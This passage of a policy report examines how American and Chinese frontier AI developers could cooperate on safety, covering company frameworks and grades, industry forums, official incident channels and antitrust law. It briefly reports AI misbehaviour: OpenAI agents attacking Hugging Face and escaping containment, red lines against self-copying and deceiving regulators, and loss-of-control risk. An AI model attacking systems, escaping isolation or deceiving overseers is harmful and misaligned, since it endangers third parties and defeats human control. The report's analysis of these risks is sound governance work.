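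There are some signs of change. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, and in October it reported a new safety department at ByteDance. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. No leader of the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's Index signed it. But Zhang's signature binds Z.ai even less than the Seoul Commitments do, and the company has not yet published the framework it promised in those commitments.

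#### A framework from a state-backed laboratory

The most complete Chinese safety framework is the one that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's head Brian Tse, lists it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and crossing it calls for a halt to development, deployment or both. This is very close to the Seoul approach and goes well beyond the Chinese AI Safety Commitments.

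The two organisations also used it to assess more than 20 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. They ran tests with Inspect, a program from UK AISI, so British and Chinese testers can already use some of the same tools.

But the framework is a laboratory's advice and doesn't commit DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company to anything, so a foreign developer would be wrong to cite it as evidence of safe practices at Chinese companies. Its main value for cooperation is as a template. Z.ai, for example, could keep its promise to publish a framework by adopting this one with modest changes.

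### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year. For the July 2026 grades, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and five of the nine companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese AI scientist Zeng Yi, then graded the areas they knew best. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. The table shows three of the six areas.

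| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Published its own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | No |
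| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral AI | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The grades don't divide neatly by country. The lowest-scoring company is European, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Since the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and both xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Meta has risen from D to D+.

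A common objection is that the Index rewards disclosure rather than safety. This is partly intentional, since the Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' practices visible so that concern for their reputations will push them to improve. But one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and others are whether it signed various pledges. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety from one that merely says little about it.

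All three Chinese companies received an F in risk assessment, where reviewers depend on documents. In current harms, which relies more on tests of how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba received a C-, close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. Disclosure therefore seems to explain much of the gap for Z.ai and Alibaba, but less of it for DeepSeek, which also did badly on current harms.

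The objection is weaker when the question is whether companies can cooperate. A developer deciding whether to trust a rival can't take account of precautions it doesn't know about. If DeepSeek tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing, the tests may protect its users, but they give OpenAI no reason to be more careful in return.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment and turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. The company now promises only to consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

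Anthropic argues that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace while Anthropic lost ground. In the worked example of two competing developers, one developer's care lowered the risk only slightly if its rival went fast, which lends the argument some support.

The critics reply that if every company excuses itself because its rivals are less strict, no company has to be strict. One reviewer for the Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had been the best-known example of a developer accepting a firm limit, so its competitors can now more easily argue that such limits are unrealistic. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to restore the pledge.

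However, OpenAI had made an exception for competition before Anthropic did. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors did. The Index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. Competitive pressure seems to explain all four retreats better than one company's example does.

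In a stag hunt, where each developer does best by matching the other, both need a conditional promise such as "we will pause if you do." The promise only helps if the other side knows what would trigger the pause and who would decide. Anthropic's policy is too vague for that, because a Chinese developer can't tell how large a lead Anthropic would consider significant.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises less about what it will decide, but the policy does improve transparency. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its systems and how it decided whether to continue, and outsiders review some of these reports. The Index's reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine.

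It is debatable whether any of this breaks the Seoul Commitments. They allow a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, but their rule about stopping has no exception for companies with fast competitors. Western companies have moved closer to the Chinese position by retreating from that rule, when the hope had been that Chinese companies would move towards theirs.

### Do companies follow their own rules?

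Most of the evidence on this comes from the companies. The Index lists Meta's framework as substantially implemented and those of Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, but the institute says it can't verify what companies tell it. It found almost no truly independent reviews of the companies' safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind let outsiders test models before release, but they offer to pay these testers, who may then hesitate to publish harsh results.

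Tests can also come too late to serve their purpose. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. If a model could help its users steal data or could act against instructions, OpenAI's own staff and systems would already have been exposed. The Seoul Commitments call for risk assessment before deployment, but a company can argue that internal use doesn't count as deployment.

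Companies sometimes hold models back. Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. The company did not offer the general public a model of this kind until June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with additional safeguards. This is encouraging, but fear of lawsuits or government intervention could have led to the same decision without any framework.

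Information sharing between Western companies has also made some progress since the White House study. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the members exchanged any urgent warnings or only routine notices.

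OpenAI was unusually clear about sharing with governments, telling the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. In the White House study, the company had earned the point for sharing information with the government because it had an agreement on testing. The two findings are consistent, since giving a government access to models is different from promising to report an accident. California law now requires large developers to report certain serious incidents anyway, usually within 15 days.

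There is even less evidence about whether Chinese companies have kept their promises. Z.ai has no framework, so outsiders can't check whether it follows one. Open weights help a little, since anyone can test the finished model. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, for example, Z.ai had published no results on how well the model resists hijacking by malicious instructions, so CAISI ran the tests itself. Such tests can show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer tested it before release.

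### Have the promises reduced the risk?

Nobody has compared companies that signed a safety pledge with similar companies that didn't, as researchers have done for chemical plants. There are too few frontier developers for good statistics, and AI has no equivalent of the factory emissions data that made those studies possible. Mistral AI signed the Seoul Commitments but scored lower in the Index than Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to treat a signature as evidence of safety.

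CAICT, which drafted the Chinese commitments, published security tests of Chinese coding models in November 2025, nearly a year after the first companies had signed. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 tests and receive certificates. Companies with weak models may not register, so good results would not necessarily be typical of Chinese models.

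Concordia AI, which monitors Chinese and foreign models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was not. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Part of the rise may be due to a new version of its monitoring platform, which it introduced in July.

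These trends can't show whether the promises worked, because the risk depends on what models can do as well as on how well companies protect them. A developer might keep every promise and halve the share of dangerous requests that its model answers, but the danger could still grow if the new model's answers are far more useful to an attacker. The promises may have prevented an even larger increase, but no one can observe what the same companies would have done without them. The effect of the promises will become harder to judge now that California requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, since any improvement could be due to the law.

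## Through which channels do the two sides talk?

American and Chinese frontier developers have no known channel of their own for discussing safety regularly or warning each other of an emergency. Most of their contact is indirect or concerns other business. Scientists from both countries meet at unofficial dialogues, and companies meet at trade fairs and in open-source projects. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue and to set up an incident channel for quickly warning each other of a serious event involving an AI system.

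### Industry bodies

The Partnership on AI once had both American and Chinese members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 as a non-profit where companies, universities and campaign groups could work out good practices for AI. Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member and left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost of membership. There is no public evidence that it left for political reasons, although relations between the two countries had become much worse by then.

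Baidu's membership in the Partnership on AI did little to address catastrophic risk, because the group worked mainly on issues such as fairness, transparency and the effects of AI on work. The Partnership's most relevant project, a public database of AI incidents, opened only after Baidu had left.

The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024, and all six companies are American. No Chinese developer is known to belong. When the founders announced the Forum in 2023, they asked that members develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe and contribute to the Forum's work. They did not restrict membership by country. A Chinese developer without a published safety framework would find it hard to prove that commitment, and the American members would still have to accept a competitor that their government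 distrusts.

Under their 2025 agreement, the Forum's members tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A vulnerability might be a prompt that gets several companies' models to answer dangerous questions. A threat might be a group of hackers who open accounts with one developer after another. A dangerous capability might be an unexpected skill at breaking into computer networks. A company that receives a warning can look for the same problem in its own models or records.

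In April 2026 the Forum's members were also sharing information about Chinese competitors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Sharing helps because a company copying several models can spread its requests over many accounts and developers, so each developer sees only part of the pattern.

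The Forum, a Western safety body, was thus working against Chinese companies. Its members can defend this as safety work, since a distilled copy of a model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but they also had an obvious commercial motive. The episode suggests that fierce rivals will share sensitive information when the same activity harms them all. It also makes the Forum ill-suited to including a Chinese developer. A company suspected of distillation would be joining a group that collects evidence against it, and the other members would have to drop the subject or discuss it without that company.

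The nearest Chinese counterpart, the AI Industry Alliance, is similarly limited because the companies that signed its safety commitments are all Chinese. The Forum and the Alliance have no known arrangement for passing warnings to each other.

Developers from both countries contribute to some of the same software projects. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the American non-profit Linux Foundation, announced new projects that included OpenAI's Open Responses and Alibaba's OpenSandbox, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Open Responses deals with how applications communicate with models. OpenSandbox provides isolated environments in which AI agents can run without reaching other systems. Such isolation is useful for safety, and because the code is open source, rivals can check for themselves how it works. But this is software the two companies are happy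 to publish, and neither has promised to tell the other when an agent breaks out of its isolated environment.

### Unofficial talks

Some Western developers have met Chinese experts in private. In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva to discuss AI risks and safety research. The Financial Times reported the talks the following January. The Chinese participants could take ideas back to officials in Beijing, but they couldn't change how DeepSeek or Alibaba tested its models. The meetings led to no public agreement between companies.

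The International Dialogues on AI Safety are easier to assess because the scientists who take part publish statements. The first statement, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The second, issued in Beijing in March 2024, set red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving its regulators. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats these two statements as evidence that the countries can work together on AI. A third statement, from Venice in September 2024, urged governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

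It is hard to tell what the statements changed. Nine months after the Beijing meeting, the first signatories of the Chinese AI Safety Commitments accepted no red lines. Shanghai AI Laboratory included red lines in its July 2025 framework, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel two years after the Venice statement. The dialogues may have contributed to both, but the Seoul Commitments already contained similar thresholds, and governments have used hotlines since the Cold War. If the dialogues had any influence, it reached research institutes and officials before companies.

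The two sides seem to have common ground. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and developers' descriptions of their own models. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, before the Trump administration changed American policy, and about twice as many came from China as from the United States. Documents also show only what governments and companies are willing to write down. Two developers can both call reliability important and still disagree about whether to delay a model's release.

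Experts from the two sides have held roughly a dozen unofficial dialogues on AI since 2023. The Geneva talks are the clearest known case of frontier developers taking part. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political. But she reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly.

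Xiao Qian is deputy director of a Tsinghua University centre that takes part in such dialogues, so she has an interest in seeing more of them. Her explanation for the decline is still plausible: researchers worry that an honest technical discussion could cause political or legal trouble for themselves or their companies, or make later travel harder. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. A neutral venue would help with travel, but a developer's employee would still need the company's permission to describe a failure it had not made public.

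### Conferences and joint research

At China's two best-known technology conferences, safety comes up in speeches, but contact between companies is mostly commercial. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to AI safety and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Xiao, some in American policy circles saw this as China's answer to the American-led Pax Silica. An American developer that joined the new organisation's work might therefore appear to be taking China's side.

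Global Times reports that Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. They were there to sell chips, computers and software. A visitor who co-chairs an International Telecommunication Union initiative on identity for AI agents suggested that Chinese and American companies could work with European partners on common protocols and safeguards for agents. Protocols that let agents from different developers work together could also limit what those agents may do to each other's systems.

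Business ties may be more useful for safety than the conferences. Global Times also reports that Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers in October and that Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's R1 to its own. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A cloud provider has a commercial reason to know whom to call at the developer if something goes wrong with a model, and it could use the same contact to report a dangerous flaw. There is no sign that either company has used this position to pass safety warnings between the two sides.

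Academics have much older ties. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in AI safety and has stayed first since. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, so the national totals overlap. The figures also leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they can't show whether joint safety research has grown or shrunk since AI became a major dispute between the two governments. Xiao's account suggests that such research has become harder.

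A joint paper can spread a safety method to every developer that reads it. It takes months to write and contains only what both sides are willing to publish, so it is no use in an emergency. But the authors get to know each other, and one of them may later work for a developer.

### The official dialogue

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, then had no official dialogue on it for more than two years. According to Xiao, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports more cautiously that the two leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it.

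The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and China's commerce ministry called the AI part of their trade talks the first dialogue on the subject, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In a CNBC interview, he said both sides had agreed to set one up, according to iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

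Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington later that week. On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

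One advantage of attaching AI to the trade talks is that Bessent and He already meet regularly and can speak for their leaders. But neither man's office tests AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the safety talks as well. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Bessent described the American plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would directly help developers, since they do most of that testing. But he named no company that would take part, and he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

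#### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same interview, Bessent said that American developers' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

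The leaders' meeting was not the technical exchange that Bessent had promised, because time was short and trade and Iran were also on the agenda. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a separate AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks. On 24 November, the caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. There is no public confirmation that officials held it. The incident channel is still an agreement in principle, with no published contact points or procedures.

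The wider relationship has been mixed since then. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China called the new rules a violation of the leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended its pause on some mineral export curbs, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which gives them another chance to settle how the channel would work.

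### Who is missing from the room?

The table shows who takes part in each channel and what they exchange. None of them regularly brings together safety staff from American and Chinese frontier developers.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they exchange | Are developers from both sides present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities and signs of distillation | No |
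| AI Industry Alliance | Chinese companies, under ministry guidance | Shared commitments | No |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Contributors including OpenAI and Alibaba | Public software | Yes, but not to report incidents |
| Geneva talks, 2023 | Western developers and Chinese experts | Views on risks and safety research | Western developers only |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Mainly scientists | Ideas and joint statements | Not as official representatives |
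| Shanghai and Wuzhen conferences | Officials, researchers and companies | Speeches, products and business contacts | Some, mostly for business |
| Official dialogue and incident channel | Government officials | Views on risk; later, testing practices and warnings | None announced |

Lim and Kok see the lack of private-sector involvement as a major gap in the official plan. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, thinks the two sides could easily set up a notification system but doubts whether they will use it effectively. Experience with earlier hotlines between the two governments gives some reason for this doubt. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

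After an AI incident, a government may not know that one of its own companies is responsible, a difficulty that didn't arise with the Belgrade bombing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. By OpenAI's own account, the company found out only on 20 July that its agents had probably done it. If they had attacked a Chinese hospital network instead, Chinese officials could have spent a week wondering whether it was a deliberate American attack, and American officials would have had no explanation to give them. A government hotline can shorten the delay only after the developer has understood what happened and told its government.

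If the Chinese government learned that an agent was using a particular flaw, it would still have to warn the companies that run the affected systems. Each extra step takes time, and an official without technical training may leave out details that an engineer needs. A direct line between developers' security teams would avoid some of these steps.

Xiao calls this separation of technical knowledge from government authority an "expertise-authority gap". She proposes starting with emergency contacts in the relevant government agencies and connecting officials more systematically with technical experts. That would be a sensible start, but agency contacts won't help much until each agency also knows whom to call at any hour at every frontier developer.

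The agreement announced in September also leaves basic terms open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the line. Chinese negotiators apparently intended to deal with these details in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the September talks were too short for specific questions. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what makes a risk major, then on which incidents they must report and how quickly.

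### Can companies act before their governments?

Developers are the first to know when one of their models fails, which is a good reason for them to start talking without waiting for diplomats. There are precedents for this. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Z.ai signed the Seoul Commitments although China did not join the governments' statement at the same summit. Nuclear operators also founded WANO before the Cold War ended.

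A channel between companies might also last longer than one between governments. The official AI talks stopped for two years after a single meeting. If developers' safety teams had been in regular contact during that time, the officials who resumed the talks in 2026 would have had a working practice to build on. Companies can also start small, since two security teams can exchange telephone numbers without first agreeing on tariffs, chips or what superintelligence means.

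Open-weight models already allow some cooperation without a channel between the two sides. Xiao reports that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. This depended on Z.ai having already published a suitable model, and publishing it did not give Z.ai a way to learn what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

The argument that companies can't act alone is strongest for Chinese developers. They must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, so a developer that warned an American rival first would take a large risk for little commercial gain. Even the pledge that encourages Chinese companies to share safety experience abroad came from institutions close to the state, so a company would probably seek official approval before acting on it.

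American developers are freer to speak, but they also have reasons to be cautious. Shortly before the Wuzhen conference, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. An American company that announced regular safety talks with DeepSeek a week later would have had to justify them to Congress, its government customers and perhaps its investors. Meeting in China has also become less attractive. Before the Miami summit, the US government warned companies that new Chinese regulations could limit some managers' and employees' ability to enter or leave the country, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules target no particular country.

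If an American AI agent damaged Chinese infrastructure, OpenAI or Anthropic could explain how the agent had escaped. But even with permission to speak, neither company could credibly assure Beijing that American intelligence had nothing to do with the attack. Only the US government could give that assurance, and China might not believe it. Technical details from the developer would make the government's explanation easier to check, so such an incident calls for both.

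How much permission companies need therefore depends on what they want to exchange. They can already read each other's published safety reports and contribute to the same open-source tools. Setting up security contacts probably requires only that neither government objects. Regular talks about unreleased models, or any agreement to limit development, would need clear approval, at least in China. In Geneva in 2023, Western developers talked to Chinese experts without a formal agreement between the governments, but neither side had to reveal much.

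California might offer another channel. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could go first, building trust and creating institutions that others could later adopt. The state is home to several leading American developers and already has a law on frontier AI. But it can't promise China anything about national security or lift federal restrictions, so it would be better suited to hosting technical meetings than to running an incident channel.

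The quickest practical step would be to bring developers into the official dialogue. Safety staff from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek could compare testing methods in a Track 1.5 meeting, where the presence of officials would give the companies political cover. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is an obvious occasion for this, and Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Some participants would be less frank in front of officials, but each developer's engineers would still meet the people they might later need to contact.

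## What do competition, export and secrecy laws allow?

Developers can usually publish a safety method without breaking any of these laws. They take a greater legal risk if they share information privately with a foreign rival or agree with one to delay a product. Competition law is the main obstacle to joint delays. American export control and Chinese secrecy law matter more for warnings and test results, because those laws mostly cover information that is not yet public. This is a problem for safety because a company that finds a dangerous flaw often has good reason to keep it private until it is fixed.

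### Competition law

If OpenAI and Anthropic exchange a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, each company still decides alone what to sell, when and at what price, so customers lose nothing. But if they agree that neither will release a new model before July, their customers have to wait, and neither company can win the other's customers by releasing first. Removing this competition makes racing less tempting, but it may also make the pause illegal.

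Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but warns that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, a classic antitrust offence. The law firm Holland & Knight says in *AI Pacing Agreements* that no safety argument is likely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. It adds that a court would take a very different view of companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

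In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who call for a joint slowdown because racing is dangerous are making a similar argument.

A court might allow a pause that is part of a wider project. Courts sometimes accept an "ancillary restraint", a restriction that a legitimate joint venture needs to work. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that this doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument would be plausible if two developers tested a new model together and delayed its release until the tests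 ended, but much weaker for an open-ended pause without joint work. No court is known to have ruled on either kind of agreement between AI developers.

#### Rules in Europe and China

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the European counterpart of Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, and it can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Private lawsuits can cost more. Mastercard faced a £14 billion claim in Britain after a Commission decision that had imposed no fine.

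Hua and Belfield conclude that carefully designed cooperation on AI should not cause serious problems under competition law. Companies can design an agreement that doesn't restrict competition. Otherwise, they can claim an exemption by showing that the agreement brings real improvements, that consumers share in them, that every restriction is necessary and that some competition remains.

One of the fourteen forms is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to start assisting it. Felstead points out that a company may stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Putting the clause into practice could therefore create an agreement to restrict output. The charter also doesn't define a safety-conscious project, so it is hard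 to tell when OpenAI would have to act.

A case from the car industry shows how lawful cooperation can become unlawful. Several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to cut them further than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. AI developers could agree on a minimum of safety testing, but they would break the law if they also agreed not to exceed it. The Commission may also be unsympathetic to a slowdown. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In most of the race models, however, competition increases risk.

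China's Anti-Monopoly Law explicitly prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology or products. It exempts some agreements that set common standards or serve the public interest, if the companies can show that competition survives and consumers benefit. An agreement to pause AI development might qualify, but the regulator's decision would probably depend on whether the government wanted a pause.

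All three laws can apply to agreements made abroad. A waiver from the US government would therefore not protect OpenAI in the EU, and regulators in all three places could examine a pause agreed between OpenAI and DeepSeek. A government order can also protect companies. Chinese vitamin C makers lost an American price-fixing case and faced a judgment of about $147 million, but in 2021 an appeals court threw the case out because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. A Chinese developer whose government had ordered it to pause could make a similar argument in an American court.

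#### How did antitrust doubts limit American companies in 2026?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had already agreed to warn each other of threats, but the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that antitrust concerns had prevented any discussion of how to counter it.

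The companies worry partly about the kind of data involved. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) notes that this assurance does not cover information that reveals business details or affects prices. To trace a distillation campaign, developers may have to pool large amounts of user data, some of which they also use to set prices.

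Companies have also had less general guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A developer can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. An engineer who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models can't wait that long, and a company lawyer who is unsure of the law may advise against contacting a rival. In April 2026 the acting head of the department's antitrust division also warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

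Much of the evidence for this chilling effect comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article, for example, was written by people who had drafted their own proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. Companies may also find it convenient to blame the law when they don't want to help a competitor. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Antitrust doubts seem to have slowed and narrowed cooperation between American companies, but they didn't prevent it.

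#### A waiver, guidance or a new law?

That same month Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers hold certain conversations about safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks such companies want barriers against newcomers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made much the same complaint.

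The Justice Department has been more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, then head of its antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department and the FTC had also asked the public what new guidelines on cooperation should cover. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or quick answers about specific plans. One said industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

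Guidance would be quick to write and easy to change, but it would bind only the agencies. Customers and competitors could still sue, and courts could disagree with the agencies. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) already reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 could offer firmer protection if it passes. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance in good faith about serious AI security risks, including AI helping with weapons and humans losing control of AI. They could also agree to delay or limit development or release. Before acting on such an agreement, they would have to send the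 Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

The bill also contains safeguards. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Companies that received information would need internal controls to keep it from being used for other purposes. Even if they met these conditions, the government could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk.

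The bill is aimed mainly at cooperation against China. The first risk it lists is that China or another hostile state could steal, distil or weaponise AI. It doesn't expressly exclude Chinese companies as partners, but an American developer that shared information with DeepSeek would have to prove that doing so served security. The exemption would therefore be much easier to use for a pact between OpenAI and Google than for one with a Chinese rival.

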